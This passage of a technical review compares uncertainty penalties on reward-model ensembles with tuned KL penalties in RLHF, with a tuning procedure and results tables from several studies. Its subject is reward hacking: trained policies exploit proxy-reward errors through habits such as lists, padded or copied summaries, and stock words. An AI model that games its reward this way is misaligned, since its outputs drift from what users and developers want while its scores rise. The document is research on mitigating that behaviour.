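
The uncertainty weight and the KL coefficient β need tuning together. Houliston and colleagues show that, with a penalty u, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp((r − u)/β), before rescaling. A deduction of 1.2 points thus lowers a response's log-probability by 12 at β = 0.1 and by 120 at β = 0.01, also before rescaling. The ranking by penalized reward stays the same, but the smaller β makes the policy respond much more strongly to differences in penalized reward, including those caused by errors in u. Zhai and colleagues accordingly keep separate coefficients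 for the two penalties.

The following procedure uses cheap tests to limit the number of training runs.

1. **Standardize the rewards.** Give the ensemble members a common zero point for each prompt. Then divide all their scores by one fixed number s, the typical standard deviation of the mean reward among reference responses to the same prompt. Keep s constant throughout training. To convert settings from the old scale, multiply λ by s and divide β by s; k stays the same.

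2. **Check that the uncertainty is informative.** Take the highest-scoring responses from a stored pool and have an independent judge rate them. Among responses with similar rewards, those with a larger spread should get lower ratings on average. If they do not, no weight will make the penalty useful.

3. **Bracket the weight by re-ranking.** Try about ten weights, each twice the previous one, on the stored pool. Start the range where the penalty begins to change the winner on a noticeable share of prompts, perhaps 5%. End it where the judge's ratings fall clearly below their peak. For a standard-deviation penalty with m members, there is no reason to go above √(m − 1). The judge has to rate each distinct winner only once, and neighboring weights will often share winners.

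4. **Run a small joint grid.** Combine three values of β, spaced by a factor of about three, with three weights from the bracket and a weight of zero. This takes twelve runs. At the two days per PPO run that Zhang and colleagues needed on eight GPUs, the full grid would take 24 days, so shorter runs or a smaller policy may be necessary. Extend the grid if the best setting lies on its edge. PPO may need a larger weight than best-of-n did, because it can reach responses that the pool does not contain.

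5. **Select with a judge that is independent of the reward model.** People are the safest choice. A language model can substitute if it comes from a different model family and learned from different preference data, and if people check a sample of its verdicts. Compare saved checkpoints as well as final policies, so that a run which peaks early gets a fair hearing. Neither the proxy reward nor the penalized reward should decide. If the judge cannot separate several neighboring settings, take one from the middle of the group.

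6. **Confirm on fresh seeds and unused prompts.** Retrain the chosen setting and the best setting without an uncertainty penalty, with at least three new seeds each. Retrain the reward ensemble for some of these runs too, because a weight can suit the accidents of one ensemble. The confirmation is necessary because the best of twelve noisy results is usually lucky. With 400 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If all twelve settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would still appear about 4 points better than it is.

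## Testing the penalty against a well-tuned KL penalty

A KL penalty needs no ensemble or uncertainty estimate, and a developer sets it with a single number, β. An uncertainty penalty is worth adding only if it achieves something that a better β would not. Many published gains do not establish this, because the run without the uncertainty penalty may have no KL penalty, an untuned β, or only one reward model when the penalized run has five.

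### What a fair comparison needs

The choice of β can matter more than the uncertainty penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against reward models learned from human preferences, then scored the policy's answers with a larger reward model. The table shows these scores for reward models with 220 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

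| Reward | β = 0.025 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.35 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| Mean of five | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.24 | 1.59 | 1.43 | 0.95 |

A study that fixed β at 0.025 would measure a gain of 0.59 for the penalized ensemble over a single model. With the best β for each rule, the gain is 0.15, and only 0.08 of that comes from the penalty.

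Both sides of the comparison also need the same number of attempts. The twelve-run grid in the tuning procedure above has nine penalized settings and three with KL alone. If all twelve were equally good and their measured win rates had independent errors of 2.5 points, the best of nine would look about 1.6 points better on average than the best of three. The procedure's final retraining on fresh seeds removes this advantage if only the new runs count. Testing nine values of β for KL alone would also remove it.

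Comparing only the final scores of two policies can mislead because the policies usually end at different KL divergences. Plotting the judge's score against divergence shows whether the penalized policy is better at the same divergence or has merely stayed closer to the reference model. How a study obtains the points on the curve also matters. Coste and colleagues record both quantities throughout each training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy halfway through training may not be the best one at its divergence, since longer training could find a better policy at the same divergence. They train a separate policy for each β for 20,000 steps and plot only the last checkpoint.

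Ensembles also use more compute. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that scoring with an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took 4.04 times as long as scoring with one, and training took about four hours instead of one. A fair test therefore needs two more baselines. The plain mean of the same ensemble, with its own tuned β, separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of averaging. A single larger reward model shows whether the extra compute would have helped more if used to increase model size.

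A fair comparison should use each run's best checkpoint and a judge that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Both points matter for the results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Dynalize, has a language model describe suspicious habits in the policy's answers and then penalizes them. On a counseling benchmark, Dynalize ended 0.43 points above training on the reward model alone, but the gap between the best checkpoints was only 0.23. GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged this benchmark. A second judge, Kimi-K3, gave a similar gap of 0.28 between the best checkpoints, so the gain doesn't depend on that overlap.

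### The reported gains

The table applies these criteria to the main experiments with policy training.

| Study | Policy and reward models | KL weight | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4B policy; five proxies of 7M, 44M or 1.3B | Best final score for each rule in the main runs | The gold model that labeled the data | Variance penalty beats single models in 60.2% (clean labels) and 63.0% (noisy) of comparisons |
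| Eisenstein and colleagues | T5-large and PaLM-2-XXS policies; five reward models of 220M, 770M or 3B | Swept for every rule | Larger T5 reward model; PaLM-2-Large | Averaging helps; subtracting a standard deviation adds nothing on average |
| Zhang and colleagues (AdvPO) | 7B policy and reward model | 0.05 in policy comparisons, 0 in the overoptimization test | GPT-4 and people; gold model | AdvPO wins every comparison, none of them against a tuned β |
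| Zhai and colleagues (UP-RLHF) | 1.3B and 7B policies; five adapters | The ablation varies the penalty, not β | Gold models | The penalty removes the ensemble mean's overoptimization |
| Sun and colleagues (PURM) | 3B policy; 8B reward model | The comparison varies the reward, not β | GPT-4o-mini | 54.7% against 49.1% for an ordinary reward model |
| Dai and colleagues (BSPO) | 7B policy; proxies of 774M to 2.7B | Several values in a separate test | The gold model that labeled the data | BSPO scores highest; both penalized ensembles overoptimize |
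| Fu and Xue | 1.1B policy; four reward models of 1.1B | 0.01 for every rule | GPT-4.1 nano; 13B reward model | The plain mean appears stronger than both penalized ensembles |

The papers in the first two rows come closest to a fair test because both vary β for every reward rule. AdvPO used fixed settings of 0.05 and 0, so its results cannot show a gain over a tuned KL penalty. PET, the pessimistic reward model, was compared with PPO with a KL penalty but led by only 0.6 points.

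### Replacing most of the KL penalty

Coste and colleagues ran PPO with 44-million-parameter proxies at several KL weights. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization and finished with higher gold rewards than the other rules, but some overoptimization remained. Adding a KL penalty with weight β = 0.01 removed it without notably reducing gold reward. With noisy labels, preventing overoptimization of a single reward model required β = 0.2, and the final gold reward was then clearly lower.

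The twentyfold difference supports the earlier objection that a high β blocks useful departures along with harmful ones. Because the uncertainty penalty discouraged many of the harmful departures, a small KL penalty was enough for the rest.

However, of the KL weights that Coste and colleagues tried, β = 0.01 rather than 0.2 gave single models their highest final gold reward. This was true even with noisy labels, where single models overoptimized. The main comparison uses β = 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the penalized policy won 60.2% of comparisons with single-model policies on clean labels and 63.0% on noisy ones. Both figures are averages over five opponents and three PPO seeds. The standard deviation across opponents was just over 3 points.

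These win rates compare policies after the last training step, so they ignore how well a run did if it peaked earlier. Stopping each single-model run at its peak would narrow the gap, but finding the peak requires a reliable measure of quality during training. The gold model provides one in the experiment, but a developer may lack an equivalent. When Coste and colleagues extended training on noisy labels from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles stayed close to their best gold reward, which is a benefit beyond the win rate for a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

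In the written answers, penalizing disagreement among the reward models reduced repetition but did not prevent a factual error. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty mostly avoided this repetition, but they wrongly placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city.

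The horizontal axis of the PPO curves in Coste and colleagues' paper shows half the average squared log ratio, not the ordinary KL divergence. This measure has less noise than the average log ratio but matches the divergence only when the two models are close. If the ratio covers whole responses, as their formula suggests, a plotted value of 150 corresponds to a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. The PPO curves can still be compared with one another, but not with best-of-n curves or with most other papers. The earlier estimate of λ assumed a divergence of 150 nats. With 17 nats or less, the matched λ falls from 8.7 to at most 2.9, much closer to the 0.5 that worked in practice.

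### Separating the penalty from averaging

Coste and colleagues also report win rates for the plain ensemble mean against single models, with noisy labels. The table splits each gain into the amount by which the mean's win rate exceeds 50% and the further increase from adding the variance penalty.

| Proxy size | Optimizer | Gain from averaging | Further gain from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | Best-of-n | 7.7 points | 3.6 points |
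| 7M | PPO | 0.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 1.3B | Best-of-n | 22.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3B | PPO | 6.2 points | 6.9 points |

Most of the benefit in best-of-n comes from averaging, but the penalty contributes more under PPO. This is probably because PPO can keep moving towards responses that one ensemble member greatly overrates. Averaging leaves part of that member's error in the reward, and the variance penalty outweighs this part once the error is large enough.

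The PPO gains over mean optimization are a fair comparison only if mean optimization used its own best KL weight β. With 44M proxies and noisy labels, that was 0.1, ten times the best value for the penalized rules. If mean optimization used 0.01 in this table, a larger β would probably close part of the gap.

### The sweep over KL weights

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the penalty's advantage holds over a wider sweep of β. They tried up to seven values for dialogue and five for TL;DR, and repeated the sweep for three sizes of reward model and for ensembles with shared and separate pretraining. Each cell in the table below gives the highest score over the sweep, measured by a larger T5 reward model.

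| Task, reward model size | Single | Shared pretraining: mean | Median | Mean − σ | Separate pretraining: mean | Median | Mean − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.69 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
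| TL;DR, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.25 |

Averaging raises the best score in all twelve ensembles, by a mean of 0.32. Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean raises it further in five ensembles, lowers it in six and leaves it unchanged in one, for an average change of −0.01. Using the median instead of the mean lowers the score by 0.03 on average. The published scores have no error margins, so a difference of a few hundredths in one ensemble means little, but the lack of a consistent direction across twelve comparisons is fairly good evidence that the standard deviation penalty added nothing once β was tuned for each rule.

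Two limits of the test work against the uncertainty penalty. The first is that Eisenstein and colleagues tried only one weight for it, k = 1. The second is that, with 3B reward models, every ensemble rule did best at the smallest KL weight β in the sweep. An ensemble with the uncertainty penalty should tolerate a weaker KL penalty than one without it, so the sweep may have stopped just before the range where the uncertainty penalty would help.

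The disagreement with Coste and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. The closest match in this table to their small reward models is the 220M ensemble with shared pretraining, where the uncertainty penalty helps on both tasks, by 0.08 and 0.03. It helps more at low β, where all the small reward models overoptimize badly. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels also cause more errors on which ensemble members can differ. The uncertainty penalty thus seems to help most when reward models are weak and the KL penalty is light.

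The same study includes the minimum in its best-of-n experiments. The table gives win rates over the initial policy for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, using n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Reward | TL;DR, 3B | TL;DR, 220M | Dialogue, 3B | Dialogue, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 68.5% | 77.9% | 72.7% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 72.1% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
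| Mean − σ | 89.5% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 72.7% | 79.2% | 74.1% |

Here too the cautious rules lead only with the smallest reward models, and only on TL;DR.

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may miss their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM-2-Large, which was not trained on those data, to compare answers from the trained and initial policies. It judged each pair in both orders, with eight samples per order and a majority vote. PaLM-2 also rated ensembles above single models, but its win rates showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the T5 scores did. The best β according to T5 may therefore be too small.

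### What separate pretraining and larger models add

Separate pretraining improves the ensemble mean by 0.14 on average in the sweep. The 25 reward models of each size have nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. At 3B on TL;DR, they average 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when selecting from the same 16 summaries, two 3B models with shared pretraining choose the same one 57% of the time, while two with separate pretraining do so only 40% of the time.

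Shared pretraining also hides overestimates. When a 3B reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, it gives its choice an average score of 2.88. Models that share its pretraining give the same summaries an average of 2.63, and models with separate pretraining give them 2.35. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore reveals about half as much overestimation as one whose members were pretrained separately (0.25 versus 0.53 points). Neither kind of ensemble detects errors common to all five pretrained networks.

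The sweep also allows a rough comparison between one large reward model and five smaller ones of similar total size. Five 770M models have more parameters in total than one 3B model, and five 220M models have more than one 770M model. The single larger model beats the ensemble with shared pretraining in all four comparisons, whichever rule the ensemble uses. For dialogue, one 3B model scores 2.32, and five 770M models score 2.20 with their best rule. For TL;DR, the scores are 1.73 and 1.66. Separate pretraining raises the ensemble's TL;DR score to 2.04, above the single model's, but requires five pretraining runs. The T5 judge may favor larger T5 reward models because they are more similar to it. Still, a developer with enough compute for five small reward models should first try one larger model with a tuned β.

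### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for mistakes that disagreement cannot reveal by comparing policies trained on an ensemble's mean with policies trained on its individual members. They used 770M reward models with separate pretraining, so the five networks were as diverse as the study could make them. They describe five habits:

| Task | Habit | Change during training |
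|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers in the form of a list | From about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| TL;DR | Longer summaries | Length doubles |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | The longest shared passage doubles |
| Factual summaries of news | Shorter summaries | Length drops quickly |
| Factual summaries of news | Fewer numbers | The share of summaries with numbers drops quickly |

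The preference data partly explain this. Annotators preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and optimization pushed both to extremes. They showed no preference for lists: about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Short summaries without numbers are easy to keep factual because they make fewer claims that could be wrong.

These plots use the ensemble mean, so they do not directly test a penalty. The list habit reached about 50% under three of the five members, so the members may have disagreed enough for a penalty to have an effect. For the factual summaries, every member led the policy to the same strategy, and both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but understate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a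 region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A KL penalty still works in that region because it penalizes behavior that the reference model rarely shows, whether or not the reward models agree about it. This is a reason to keep some KL penalty even when the uncertainty estimate looks good, and it fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the conservative ensembles needed a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to eliminate overoptimization.

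### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO, which penalizes tokens unlike the reward model's training data, with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold reward kept rising at larger KL divergences under BSPO, whereas with a KL penalty it rose consistently only close to the initial policy. A larger divergence was safe when the policy kept to text like the reward model's training data, which supports the claim that distance from the initial policy is a poor substitute for distance from that data.

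The experiment supports penalizing unfamiliar responses rather than disagreement between ensemble members. Both penalized ensembles overoptimized, which Dai and colleagues attribute to members overrating the same unfamiliar responses. They also found that the number of tokens outside the support of the training data rose sharply as the other methods overoptimized but stayed low under BSPO. The low count alone is weak evidence because BSPO penalizes exactly those tokens, but the gold reward provides a separate check. BSPO's published algorithm also keeps a KL term, so BSPO can be used alongside a KL penalty.

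Fu and Xue's results are less favorable to disagreement penalties. Their method trains a reward model with several parallel sets of layers, called experts, then merges them into a single network of ordinary size. They compared policies trained on this merged model with policies trained on three kinds of ensemble. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate of the merged model's policies, in percentage points, for two versions that used different numbers of experts per token during training. A lower number means the ensemble's policy did better.

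| Reward used by the opponent | Four active experts | Six active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of four models | −5.3 | 4.4 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Minimum of four models | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The plain mean ranks first and the minimum last in both columns. The comparison is indirect, since the ensembles were not tested against each other and win rates need not be transitive. But all runs used β = 0.01, a light KL penalty at which a disagreement penalty should be most useful. Fu and Xue trained the reward models on human preferences, which may contain fewer random errors and more systematic ones than Coste and colleagues' artificially noisy labels, so a disagreement penalty may have had less to remove.

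The evidence is still weak because Fu and Xue do not report the variance weight, and their pairwise judge, GPT-4.1 nano, is a small model. The reward models are also inaccurate. In a separate test on preferences for helpful answers, a single model of the same size ranked 44.6% of pairs correctly, which is below chance, and the mean of four reached 55.0%. Much of the disagreement between such models may therefore be noise.

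### Larger models and other kinds of reward

Baldo and colleagues show that the problem persists in a much larger and more recent model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it against preference reward models for clinical counseling and creative writing. In both tasks, the reward kept rising while the score on an external benchmark peaked and then fell. For creative writing, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 after 200 steps. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

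Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the habits that Dynalize had found in counseling, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the policy overoptimized again, mostly through new habits. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will withstand optimization. Several reward models trained on the same preferences could plausibly share such weaknesses, although Baldo and colleagues did not test an ensemble. Their penalties instead use a separate language model, which reads the answers and can flag a habit that every reward model scores highly.

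The same paper reports that developers now mostly use verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, such as a check of the final answer or a set of unit tests, which narrows the use of uncertainty penalties. Verifiable rewards can be wrong, for instance when a test misses a bug, but there is no ensemble of learned scores whose disagreement could reveal the error. Preference reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks, where nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. The experiments in the audit table all concern learned rewards in research settings, and the largest policies of known size have 7 billion parameters. These experiments are not evidence about verifiable rewards or production systems.

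### What the small-model results can still show

The 2023 and 2024 experiments show that disagreement among reward models can provide information that a KL penalty lacks. Without that information, β could not have been lowered from 0.2 to 0.01. The mechanism, which reduces a response's reward when one model overrates it and the others do not, doesn't depend on model size.

The negative findings probably apply to larger models better than the gains do. Ensembles still shared errors even when their five members were pretrained separately, which few developers could afford to do with a large network. In practice, the members of an ensemble for a large model will share one pretrained network, and such ensembles were less diverse in every test by Eisenstein and colleagues. Larger reward models may make different mistakes, but nothing in these experiments suggests that members trained on the same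 data would stop sharing them.

The sizes of the gains and the best weights are unlikely to carry over to other setups. In the sweep, the size of the reward model mattered far more than the rule for combining ensemble members. Going from 220M to 3B raised the best single-model score on TL;DR from −0.40 to 1.73. The best β for a single model also fell as size increased, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 for dialogue and from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.01 for TL;DR. Better reward models therefore needed a weaker KL penalty over the same 20,000 steps, which leaves less for any penalty to correct. Stronger policies and longer training increase the need for a penalty, as Baldo and colleagues' declining benchmarks show. Their two tasks would be a good test of an uncertainty penalty on a larger model, comparing a single reward model, the plain mean of an ensemble and the penalized ensemble, each at its own best β.
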